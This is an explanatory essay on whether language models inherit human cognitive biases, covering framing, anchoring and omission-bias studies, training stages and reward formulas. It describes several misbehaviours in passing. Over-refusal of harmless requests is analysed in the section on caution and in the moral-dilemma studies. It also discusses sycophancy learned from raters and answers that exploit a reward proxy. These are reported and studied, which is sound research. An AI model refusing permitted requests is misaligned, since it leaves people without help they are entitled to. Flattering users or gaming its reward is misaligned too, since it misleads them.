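# Do AI systems inherit human biases? Training data, optimisation targets and the comparison with human cognitive bias

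## What bias means in people and in trained models

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgement or choice from a stated norm, such as logic, probability or consistency. Psychologists have documented more than 180 of them in people. Researchers have recently given the kinds of test used on people to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the models often err in the same direction as people. A common explanation is that the models learned these errors from people, who write most of their training material and judge many of their answers.

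McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some read the outcomes as the probability of living, others as the probability of dying. The two wordings are equivalent, since if 90% of patients survive an operation, 10% die. Yet all three groups, including the physicians, found surgery substantially more attractive in the survival wording, an example of what psychologists call the framing effect.

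Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, gave a similar case to OpenAI's GPT-4 and prompted it to answer as 500 different clinicians. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 recommended the operation in 75% of its answers under the survival wording and 12% under the mortality wording. The gap was 63 percentage points, compared with 34 among physicians in earlier work. Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no framing effect on the same case.

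A person and a model can both favour the treatment with "90% survival" over the one with "10% mortality", but not necessarily for the same reason. The person may feel dread at the word "mortality", but GPT-4 could reach the same answer in several other ways. Writers may tend to use "survival" when they recommend an operation and "mortality" when they warn against one, and a model trained to continue text would reproduce that pattern. Raters may have rewarded caution whenever death came up. Or the training data may have included the experiment itself, which appears in many textbooks. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, warn that this may happen with famous framing problems. They wrote four new scenarios, and when six models answered directly, the share choosing the safe option was 27 to 79 percentage points lower under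 loss wording than under gain wording. But all four scenarios put 600 units at risk and offer to keep a third of them for certain, as in the best-known framing problem in psychology, so the models may still have been recalling that problem.

Effects that share the name "framing" also differ. Loss wording pushed these six models towards a gamble, while mortality wording pushed GPT-4 away from surgery, the option with the more immediate risk of death. The effect can differ again when models give advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 240 high-stakes scenarios that presented the same probability as a chance of success or as a chance of failure. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of cases, nearly always into or out of "uncertain", and flipped between yes and no in only 0.63%.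 All these models are susceptible to framing, but we can infer rather little from that about what is going on inside any of them.

### Four meanings of one word

Much confusion about AI and bias arises because the word "bias" has several meanings. In public debate it usually means unfair treatment of people because of their sex, ethnicity or membership of some other group. Audits of AI systems mostly look for this kind of bias, and Talboy and Fuller (2023) complain in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* that the audits routinely ignore cognitive biases as a result. In statistics, bias means a regular error in one direction, which need not be unfair to anyone, as when bathroom scales read two kilograms heavy.

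In machine learning, inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learner go beyond its data. Suppose a program has seen the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and must predict the next. Infinitely many rules fit these numbers, and some continue with 8, others with 41. To give an answer, the program must favour some rules over others before it sees the data. Without inductive bias, a system could only repeat what it has seen. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (Waters and Honenberger, 2024) cites this as a case where bias is necessary for learning anything.

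The claim that AI systems inherit human biases is about cognitive bias, but the other senses of "bias" often appear alongside it. An inductive bias can produce a cognitive bias if assumptions that helped a learner in training cause errors on a new problem. Stereotyping is both a cognitive and a social bias.

Identifying a cognitive bias requires a stated norm, because no single answer can reveal a bias. A model that recommends surgery for lung cancer 75% of the time may be right or wrong, but that rate alone doesn't make it biased. The drop to 12% when only the wording changes is a bias because it violates the norm that equivalent descriptions should get equivalent answers. Waters and Honenberger adopt the philosopher Thomas Kelly's idea that such norms are typically symmetries, which require something to stay the same when something irrelevant changes. They think defining bias as any deviation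 from a standard is too broad, since every crime would then count as a bias.

Whether a model counts as biased can depend on the norm it is judged against. Wang and Redelmeier used two standards, the answers of human clinicians and what they call "strict axioms of rationality", and on one of their ten tests these led to different verdicts. Clinicians often neglect how common a disease is when they interpret a screening result, whereas GPT-4 got the probability right about 94% of the time for a common disease and 93% for a rare one. GPT-4 therefore differed from the clinicians because it was usually correct by probability theory.

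The norm itself can be disputed. A surgeon who chooses to say "one in ten die" rather than "nine in ten live" may be hinting at something, and a listener who takes the hint is not obviously irrational. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025), the journal version of the same review, makes the general point that departing from one ideal of reasoning sometimes brings a system closer to another. The objection seems weaker for most framing tests, because the experimenter varies the wording at random and so gives no hint, although neither a person nor a model taking the test knows that.

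### How a chatbot is made

Developers build a chatbot in stages, and each stage pushes on the model in a different way.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. The developer assembles a corpus, a body of text that may run to trillions of words, and the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text. If the model gave probability p to the piece that came next, its loss on that prediction is −log p, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss. This favours truth and consistency only to the extent that the writers of the corpus were truthful and consistent. The resulting base model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions.

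Instruction tuning supplies that tendency by continuing training on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers written by people or other models.

Comparing answers is easier than writing good ones, so developers next collect preference data. A rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. The developer uses many of these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score r. In the usual formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, this probability is 50%, and if A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

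During reinforcement learning, the chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more frequent, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the chatbot's earlier behaviour. The score stands in for the opinion of the rater, who is no longer involved at this stage.

Makers of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, add further training on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can often check the result. This training may affect cognitive bias considerably. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 models choices between gambles and found that wording the choices as gains or losses hardly affected reasoning models but strongly affected conversational ones. Comparisons of open models from the same family, with and without training for mathematical reasoning, suggested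 that this training was the main difference between the two groups. This is decent evidence that a later stage of training can suppress a framing effect, though it doesn't show where the effect came from.

Distortion can enter this process at three points.

The training corpus is the obvious source of human bias in a model. If writers react more nervously to "10% mortality" than to "90% survival", a model has to reproduce that difference to achieve a low prediction loss. However, what people write does not always match what they do. Investors who cling to losing shares seldom publish advice to do so, and a model trained on investment advice might therefore learn the opposite habit.

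Raters can pass on their own biases. A rater who is subject to framing will tend to prefer answers that respond to the framing in the same way, so the preference data will contain the same bias. Raters can also favour certain kinds of answer. If they prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, training will favour sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, even if the corpus contained no more flattery than usual.

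The proxy, the least familiar of the three, is a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of what the designers want, such as a reward model's score. The reward model is trained on a finite number of comparisons, so it gives high scores to some answers that no rater would like. Reinforcement learning moves the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, including these. The resulting error need not resemble anything a person wrote or preferred.

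It can be hard to tell whether a bias came from the raters or from the proxy. Suppose a chatbot's answers grow longer during reinforcement learning. The raters may have preferred long answers, or they may have preferred thorough ones and the reward model learned to use length as a sign of thoroughness. To find out, researchers would have to ask the raters to compare long, empty answers with short, good ones.

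### How a bias score works

Most of the experiments need a numerical measure of how biased a model is. Many later studies rely on the score introduced in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) uses it to investigate which training stage a bias comes from, and illustrates the score with anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate.

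The model reads that it is a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company and must allocate part of its testing equipment to a new protocol. The neutral prompt, or control, asks: "Which allocation level do you choose for this purpose?" There are eleven options, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The treatment prompt is identical except that another question comes first: "Do you intend to allocate more than 74% for this purpose?" Call the control answer a₁ and the treatment answer a₂. In its simple form the score is

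k × (a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

where k is 1 or −1, whichever makes the score positive when the answer moves as the human bias would predict. Here the anchor should pull the answer up, so k is −1. A model that says 40% without the anchor and 60% with it scores −1 × (40 − 60) / 60, or about +0.33. A score of zero means that the anchor made no difference, and a negative score means that the model moved away from it.

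We can learn very little from a single score. Malberg and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests for each of 30 biases, across 200 management scenarios, and included a baseline that picked its options at random. The baseline's anchoring scores averaged 0.00, as expected, but their average absolute value was 0.54, larger than for any of the 20 real models. Because random choices can produce large individual scores, only a consistent direction over many tests is evidence of bias. With signs included, the models' scores averaged 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing.

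The division also gives different scores to equal percentage-point shifts. A move from 10% to 30% scores 0.67, while a move from 70% to 90% scores 0.22. Models can start from different rates, so small differences between their scores deserve some suspicion. For two further biases, Itzhak and colleagues use a simpler measure, the share of answers that pick a given option under treatment minus the share under control. By this measure, the size of GPT-4's shift on lung surgery is 0.63.

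### What would count against the claim

The claim has two parts, which need different evidence. The inheritance part is that some of the models' systematic errors resemble human ones because they come from human text or human ratings. Malberg and colleagues make the usual argument for this, which is that people are biased and supply the data, instructions and feedback, so their biases probably enter the models. This is plausible, but it shows only that human biases could reach the models. The structural part is that other errors come from the measure a system was optimised for and have no human counterpart.

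Resemblance alone is weak evidence of inheritance, since two different learners may make the same mistake on the same hard problem. Intervention is a better test. If experimenters removed a bias from the corpus and the ratings and the model still acquired it, inheritance would not explain that bias. The case for inheritance would also be weaker if models regularly lacked biases that are common in human writing, or showed the reverse. Some evidence of this kind already exists. In tests by Malberg and colleagues, the models on average showed a strong reverse of status-quo bias, preferring change, and of the disposition effect, which is people's tendency to sell winning investments too early and keep losing ones. Ge and colleagues found that no frontier model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with those of their 360 human participants, and that the conversational models were more sensitive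 to framing than the people were. The survey *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (2024) lists earlier work in which models' errors differed from those of both adults and children.

None of this rules out inheritance. Later training may have hidden or exaggerated biases the model learned from the corpus, and advice columns may teach the opposite of what people do, as with the losing shares. But together these two explanations could account for any result, so each needs its own test. Examining the base model before later training would test the first, and examining the contents of the corpus would test the second.

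The claim that an error is structural would be wrong if the error came indirectly from a human preference. If raters choose long, empty answers when asked directly, for example, then the chatbot's padding is inherited. The claim would also be wrong if the error persisted when experimenters changed the optimisation target but kept the data the same. It is harder to establish that an error has "no human counterpart", because people also pursue proxies instead of the real goal. A teacher whose pay depends on test results may teach to the test, and a salesman on commission may sell the wrong product. To show that a model's error differs in kind from theirs, one has to identify what the model does that a person under the same incentive would not.

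## What theory predicts about biased learners

Whether we should expect a trained model to share a human error depends on why people make it. If people misjudge probabilities because they use a mental shortcut, and the shortcut shows in what they write, a model trained on their writing will probably reproduce it. If people mistake sticks for snakes because missing a snake used to be fatal, a model's own history gives it no such reason to make the mistake, although its training text may contain many examples of it.

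### Why people make systematic errors

The best-known explanation of human cognitive bias is that people often answer an easier question than the one they were asked. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) argued that people judge probabilities with heuristics, simple rules that usually work but sometimes cause severe errors. In one experiment, subjects read short personality sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. One group was told that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and another was told the reverse. By Bayes' rule, the odds of "engineer" should be 5.44 times higher for the first group, whatever the sketch contains, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. They had apparently judged how much each person resembled an engineer and ignored the mix. Subjects who saw no sketch used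 the mix correctly, but when given a deliberately uninformative sketch of a well-liked man of high ability, both groups put the chance at 50%.

The same shortcut leads to errors about sample size. Tversky and Kahneman described a town with two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, and asked which recorded more days in a year when over 60% of the babies were boys. Of 95 undergraduates, 53 answered "about the same" and 21 picked the small hospital. The small hospital should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25, because the share of boys tends to be further from 50% in small samples. The other heuristics in *Judgment under Uncertainty* are availability, judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and adjustment from an anchor.

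Evolutionary psychologists start instead from the price of mistakes. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, set out error management theory, which holds that natural selection favours whichever error costs less. The core of it takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that something rustles in the grass and the probability that it is a snake is p. Jumping away from a stick costs C_false, and staying next to a snake costs C_miss. Someone who jumps expects to lose (1 − p) × C_false, and someone who stays expects to lose p × C_miss. Jumping is better when (1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss, which rearranges to

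p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, it is better to react whenever the chance of a threat is above 1%. Over fifty rustles, each with a 2% chance of being a snake, someone who jumps every time will be wrong about 49 times and suffer 49 units of harm, while someone who never jumps will be wrong about once and suffer 99. The best policy is therefore to jump every time, even though most jumps will be false alarms. The physician Randolph Nesse called this the smoke detector principle.

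Haselton and Nettle describe an animal that must decide whether to flee from something that could be a stick or a snake, where sticks are nine times as common. If missing a snake does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the animal should flee even when a stick is more than five times as likely as a snake to produce what it sees. If snakes are rare and nearly harmless, it should wait for strong evidence before fleeing. The direction of the bias depends on how harmful each error is, and Haselton and Nettle use this to explain why people seem paranoid about some things and optimistic about others. For instance, listeners judge a sound that is growing louder to be closer than an equally distant one that is fading, which gives them more time to get out of the way.

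Johnson et al. (2013) note that researchers in several disciplines arrived at the idea independently, and take this as a sign that it is robust. The arithmetic is robust, but the historical claim is harder to test because nobody recorded how harmful false alarms were to our ancestors. A theorist who is free to choose how harmful each kind of error was can explain a bias in either direction.

McKay and Efferson distinguish biased beliefs from cautious behaviour. A person who correctly puts the chance of a snake at 2% and jumps anyway has no false belief, and ordinary expected-utility reasoning justifies the jump. Error management theory adds something new only if people actually overestimate the chance of a snake, and for that to be useful, some constraint must prevent them from holding accurate beliefs and weighing the consequences separately. Similarly, a chatbot that warns users about a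 remote danger may have estimated the danger accurately.

Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, begins with the constraints on human minds. People have little time to learn, one brain of fixed capacity, and no way to copy what they know into someone else's head. Griffiths uses the Rubik's cube to show how such constraints affect problem-solving. A computer can solve any scrambled cube in 20 moves or fewer by consulting a huge table of stored solutions. The fastest human solvers need around 50 moves, but their methods take far less memory and fit in a short booklet. Griffiths and the psychologist Falk Lieder have applied this reasoning to cognitive biases, arguing that because thinking takes time and effort, a shortcut that gives a slightly wrong answer may be the best one available. On this view, anchoring could arise because a person starts from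 a number that is already at hand and stops adjusting when more accuracy is no longer worth the effort.

Machines need not share these limits. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, learned from over 400 billion pieces of text, which by Griffiths's estimate would take more than 5,000 years to say aloud. He therefore expects systems without human limits to lack some of the traits those limits produce. But language models have their own limits. A typical model does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so it can do little calculation if it must answer in one word. Training may then favour a shortcut for much the same reason that a person would use one.

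The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that many so-called biases are not errors in the environments where people normally use the rules behind them. Haselton and Buss (2003), in *Biases in Social Judgment*, cite him among critics who regard some documented irrationalities as products of badly designed experiments, while other critics dispute the norms used to judge reasoning. The standard example is medical testing. Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, and that a test detects 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people. Many people badly overestimate the chance that someone with a positive result is ill. The problem is much easier in counts. Of 1,000 people, 10 are ill and 9 of them test positive, as do 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so the chance is 9 in 108, or about 8%. The argument is that people have always met events one at a time, and percentages are a recent invention.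 If Gigerenzer is right, the environment that matters for a language model is its training corpus, and a rule that suits the corpus may fail when the model is used for a different task.

### What copying does to an error

The loss that pretraining minimises determines how often a well-trained model should repeat a common error. Suppose a question has one right answer and one tempting wrong one, and 60% of the answers in the corpus are wrong. If the model gives the wrong answer probability q, its average loss is

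−0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q)

The loss is about 0.69 when q is 0.5 and about 0.98 when q is 0.9. It reaches its minimum, 0.67, when q is 0.6. The best predictor therefore assigns the error a probability equal to its frequency in the corpus. A model that put all its probability on the right answer would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to what most of the writers wrote.

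The developer, or sometimes the user, decides how to draw an answer from these probabilities. If the model samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, it repeats the error 60% of the time. Most systems have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36 for the wrong answer and 0.16 for the right one, so the error appears in about 69% of answers (0.36/0.52). At a temperature of zero, the model always gives the most likely answer, so the error appears 100% of the time.

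A copy can thus be more biased than the people it copies. It can also be less biased, since an error that 40% of writers make falls to about 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and disappears at zero. Lower temperatures can also widen a framing effect. If 70% of writers recommend an operation under survival wording and 40% do under mortality wording, the gap of 30 percentage points grows to 54 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 100 if the model always gives the most likely answer. GPT-4's gap of 63 points on lung surgery, compared with 34 among physicians, is well within what copying could produce. We therefore can't reject inheritance just because a model is more biased than people are, although this doesn't show that copying caused GPT-4's gap.

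However, the 60% must be the error rate in text that resembles the prompt, which may be far from the rate in the whole corpus. A question phrased like a statistics exercise tends to get an answer like those in statistics books. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that inserting the single word "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph of a response nearly doubled accuracy on reasoning problems, and that the model's internal activity moved towards the patterns associated with worked reasoning in its training data. From the third paragraph onwards, the same word lowered accuracy. Editing the training data changed the behaviour that a cue produced. A bias score from one style of prompt may therefore describe only one part of the corpus.

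### What a reward adds

Reinforcement learning alters these frequencies, and a standard result describes how. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give it in a form equivalent to

π_r(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Here x is the prompt, y is a possible answer, and r(x, y) is that answer's score. π_base(y|x) is the probability of the answer before reinforcement learning (in practice, usually after instruction tuning, despite the label "base"), and π_r(y|x) is its probability afterwards. β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers over keeping the model close to its starting point. Because of the exponential function, exp, a given advantage in score always multiplies the odds by the same factor. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must still be rescaled for the probabilities to add up to one.

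The training objective is the average score minus a penalty, and the formula gives the probabilities that maximise it. The penalty is 1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large β makes the penalty for a given change small.

Suppose that 2% of a model's answers open with a compliment, and that a compliment adds 0.5 to the score. With β = 4, training multiplies the odds of a compliment by exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.020 to 0.151, so the share of answers that open with a compliment rises from 2% to about 13%. With β = 8, it would reach about 53%. If neither compliments nor anything else about the answers affected the score, the share would stay at 2%.

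Taking logarithms makes the two sources of the habit easier to see:

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + β × (advantage in score)

The starting log-odds reflect what the model learned from its corpus, and the added term reflects what the score favours. We cannot separate the two by looking only at the finished chatbot. A habit that appears in 13% of answers may have started at 2% and increased because the score favoured it, or it may have been at 13% all along. Measuring it before reinforcement learning would show which. An inherited error can also persist despite a penalty. With β = 4, an error that starts at 60% and lowers the score by 0.5 points falls to about 17%.

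In this formula, r can contain human biases as well as π_base, because a reward model learns from people's choices. The two terms therefore don't separate human influences from artificial ones. The reward model can also contain traces of a corpus, since Christian and colleagues found that reward models trained on the same preference data differed according to the language model they started from. The formula also describes an ideal endpoint that real training only approximates.

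### Errors that nobody wrote

A model can also acquire errors that nobody made in its training corpus. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted some of these errors from the training task alone, which is to predict the next word from the words before it (autoregression). A system shaped by this task should be good at things that help with it. Similarly, Clark's nutcrackers, which have to find the thousands of seeds they bury each year, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which depend less on buried seeds. The paper predicted that models would be more accurate when a task is common on the internet and when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, with a weaker effect from how likely the question is.

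The prediction about answers rests on Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

When someone decodes a cipher, only one sentence fits the coded message, so it shouldn't matter how common that sentence is. But if a model has learned the cipher imperfectly, several sentences remain possible, and P(output), the probability of each sentence in ordinary text, helps to choose between them. Suppose the model's knowledge of the cipher favours the right sentence by nine to one, but a wrong sentence is twenty times as common in ordinary text. The odds are 20 to 9 in favour of the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained on this problem should behave as if it made this calculation, not that models actually carry it out.

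They tested the idea with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They took 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices and made very unlikely versions by replacing some words with odd ones of the same length, then shuffling the words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences correctly and 13% of the very unlikely ones, although the procedure is identical for both. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the result was a likely sentence and 53% accurate if it was not. Trouble with letters does not seem to explain these results, since GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly.

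GPT-4 also did worse on rare tasks than on common ones. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer online, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when 9/5 and 32 were changed to 7/5 and 31.

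I find the apocalypse answer the most useful example in the paper because it is fluent but wrong, and training to predict accurate text could produce it even if the corpus contained no badly decoded ciphers. This is close to what the structural part of the claim requires. It is less clear that the error has no human counterpart. McCoy and colleagues suggest that if a person can decode one rot-13 message, we might assume that they know the method and can decode any other. That is plausible, but the experiment tested two models and no people. People also rely on what is likely, as when a proofreader misses a misprint in a familiar phrase. I would expect a person decoding by hand to be slow or get a few letters wrong, rather than write a different sentence about the apocalypse, but this should be tested.

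These results are now dated, as are those of the follow-up. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, found that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. The penalty for rare tasks had mostly gone, but it returned when the tasks got harder. For example, when every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more text in its hidden reasoning for the second letters. This is roughly what the reward formula predicts, namely that training on reasoning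 shifts the earlier probabilities without erasing them.

Writing out the steps does not seem to remove the effect either. The Decoder's *Language models use a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning* describes a test in which GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 decoded shift ciphers step by step. Accuracy still depended on how likely the answer was, and also on what the models had learned in pretraining and the number of steps.

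Newer tests mostly use rare tasks rather than tasks with unlikely answers. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems in ordinary languages and five obscure ones. The best models solved every problem in Python. In the obscure languages, the best results ranged from 0% to about 11%, even when the models could see error messages and try again. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public code repositories tagged for Python, but only 2,028 for the obscure language Brainfuck and 11 for another, Shakespeare. Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the inventors of these languages deliberately made them awkward to use, for example by giving Brainfuck only eight commands.

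Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then let models edit files and run code without limit. GPT-5.4 now averaged 99.7% across four of the languages. For Brainfuck, it and Claude Opus 4.6 typically wrote a program in a familiar language, such as Python, to generate the Brainfuck code. When the experimenters forbade this, the number of problems solved out of 80 fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4.

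The models still do much better when they can do a rare task by way of a common one, but I suspect a human programmer would do the same. Rarity also does not predict which languages are hard for the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved all the problems in Whitespace, which has 125 repositories, and 70% of those in Shakespeare, but only 15% in Brainfuck, which is much more common than either. Much of the gap must come from the design of the languages.

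The evidence from mainstream programming is mixed. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025), top models solved 50 to 63% of hard problems in popular languages and 0 to 6% in less popular ones, where most failed programs did not compile. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports no positive correlation between a language's popularity and how well models write it. Its main example is a model that scored 2.35 in PHP and 2.05 in Java, but I wouldn't read much into such a small difference when both scores are so low. The evidence that models do worse on rare tasks seems fairly good. The more interesting prediction, that they do worse when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, has strong support only from models that are now old.

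### Where the predictions differ

The engineers and lawyers problem can help separate two explanations of base-rate neglect. If models learn to neglect base rates by copying people, they should do it about as often as people do in similar text, so rarely when the text reads like a textbook and often when it reads like gossip. If the neglect comes from having too little room to calculate, it should shrink when the same model can write out its working, whatever the style. GPT-4's good performance on medical screening problems fits both explanations, since textbooks contain many such problems and the calculations are short.

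Excessive caution can come from the training text or from the scoring. Prediction loss does not set separate penalties for false alarms and misses, so a base model that overestimates danger has probably learned to do so from cautious writers. Reinforcement learning can add such penalties. If the score deducts 1 point for refusing a harmless request and 99 for answering a harmful one, the best policy is to refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1%, and the chatbot will refuse many harmless requests. Swapping the two penalties while keeping the corpus the same should then remove most of the refusals. If they persist, the model was probably cautious before reinforcement learning. Loss aversion, the habit of giving a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, should likewise appear only if the corpus or the score supplies it, because a language model has no savings to protect and no evolutionary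 history of scarcity.

Some human biases should be weak or missing in models. These include habits that people act on but seldom write down, such as holding on to losing shares, and shortcuts that save people memory or effort on tasks where a model has plenty of both. Models should also make some errors that people rarely make. For example, a model that has half learned a code should often decode a message into a more ordinary sentence than the correct one.

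The formulas also give numerical predictions for interventions. If experimenters halve the share of corpus answers that contain an error, from 60% to 30%, a well-trained base model's error rate should also halve. If they change only the score, the base model's rate should stay the same, and the finished chatbot's log-odds should move by β times the change in the error's advantage. A bias that responds to neither change would count against both theories, and researchers would then have to look for its cause in the architecture or the prompt.

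Anchoring is the hardest bias to trace to a cause, because nearly every account predicts it. People may anchor to save effort, and their anchored estimates end up in the corpus, where models can copy them. But writers also repeat themselves, so a number that has just appeared in a text is more likely to appear again. Next-word prediction might therefore pull an estimate towards the anchor even if no writer had ever been biased by one. So we can infer almost nothing about the cause just from seeing a model anchor. A better experiment would remove anchored judgements from the corpus but keep the ordinary repetition of numbers, then train a new model and test whether it still anchors.

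## The same tests given to people and to models

Most psychological tests of judgement are short stories followed by a question, so researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. Binz and Schulz (2023) did this early on in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*. GPT-3 did as well as people or better on many of the stories, but small changes to a story could cause large errors, and it did very badly at causal reasoning.

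In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave language models questions that invite an intuitive but wrong answer. In a typical question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the model has to give the price of the ball. The intuitive answer is ten cents, but the correct answer is five. As models grew larger, they gave more of these intuitive wrong answers, but ChatGPT mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers prevented it from writing out its reasoning. This suggests that a human-like error in one generation of models may disappear in the next.

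Another early comparison concerned logic. People often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. One example is the argument that all flowers need water, roses need water, and so roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since the same reasoning would make dogs flowers. Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) found in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* that models, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer agreed with everyday knowledge.

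The tests by Malberg and colleagues cover far more biases, but they can't show whether a model is more biased than people, because that requires giving people the same tests.

### Doing nothing and saying no

The most detailed comparison with people concerns moral choices. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports three studies with people and models, and a fourth with models alone to look for the source of the differences. The researchers asked the models either to answer as a person would or to advise someone.

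The first study described in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) gave 22 dilemmas to 285 people from a representative US sample and to four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chatbot version of Llama 3.1). Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine were collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule. People also have this omission bias, but it is weaker.

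In the collective action problems, the models seemed more altruistic than people only when the altruistic option meant leaving things as they were, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In those cases the models chose it 99.25% of the time on average, while people chose it about half the time. When the altruistic option required action, both models and people chose it about half the time. Much of the models' extra altruism may therefore have been a preference for inaction.

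The second study, with 474 people, varied the wording so that the same act sometimes called for "yes" and sometimes for "no". In one scenario, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. One version asks whether you would leave the call to help, and the other asks whether you would stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both is inconsistent, but most of the models leaned towards "no" with either wording. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names GPT-4o as the exception.

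The third study used everyday dilemmas adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The gap between the two wordings averaged 4.6 percentage points among the 491 people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 among the four models. So the models exaggerate the human bias towards inaction and also show a wording bias that people barely have.

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The base model and Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments, showed neither. The researchers conclude that the biases probably arise when developers tune a model for use as a chatbot. This counts against the simplest kind of inheritance, in which a model copies the biases directly from its training data, though human raters could still have introduced them. The study also covered only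 one family of models.

### A larger test of inaction

In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) make five criticisms of this work. It uses only 13 pairs of dilemmas, and nearly all of them set good consequences against moral rules. The dilemmas come from older studies of people, and there was no explicit procedure for choosing them. The work also covers few families of models and tests no remedy.

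Lee and colleagues' own benchmark, OMIT, contains 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one example, a driver has hit a deer, which lies suffering in the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer unless the driver objects, and the question is whether to stop the friend. Someone who wants to end the deer's suffering should answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who wants it left alive should answer "no" and then "yes". Answering "no" both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second, and Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias. They count answering "yes" both times as action bias.

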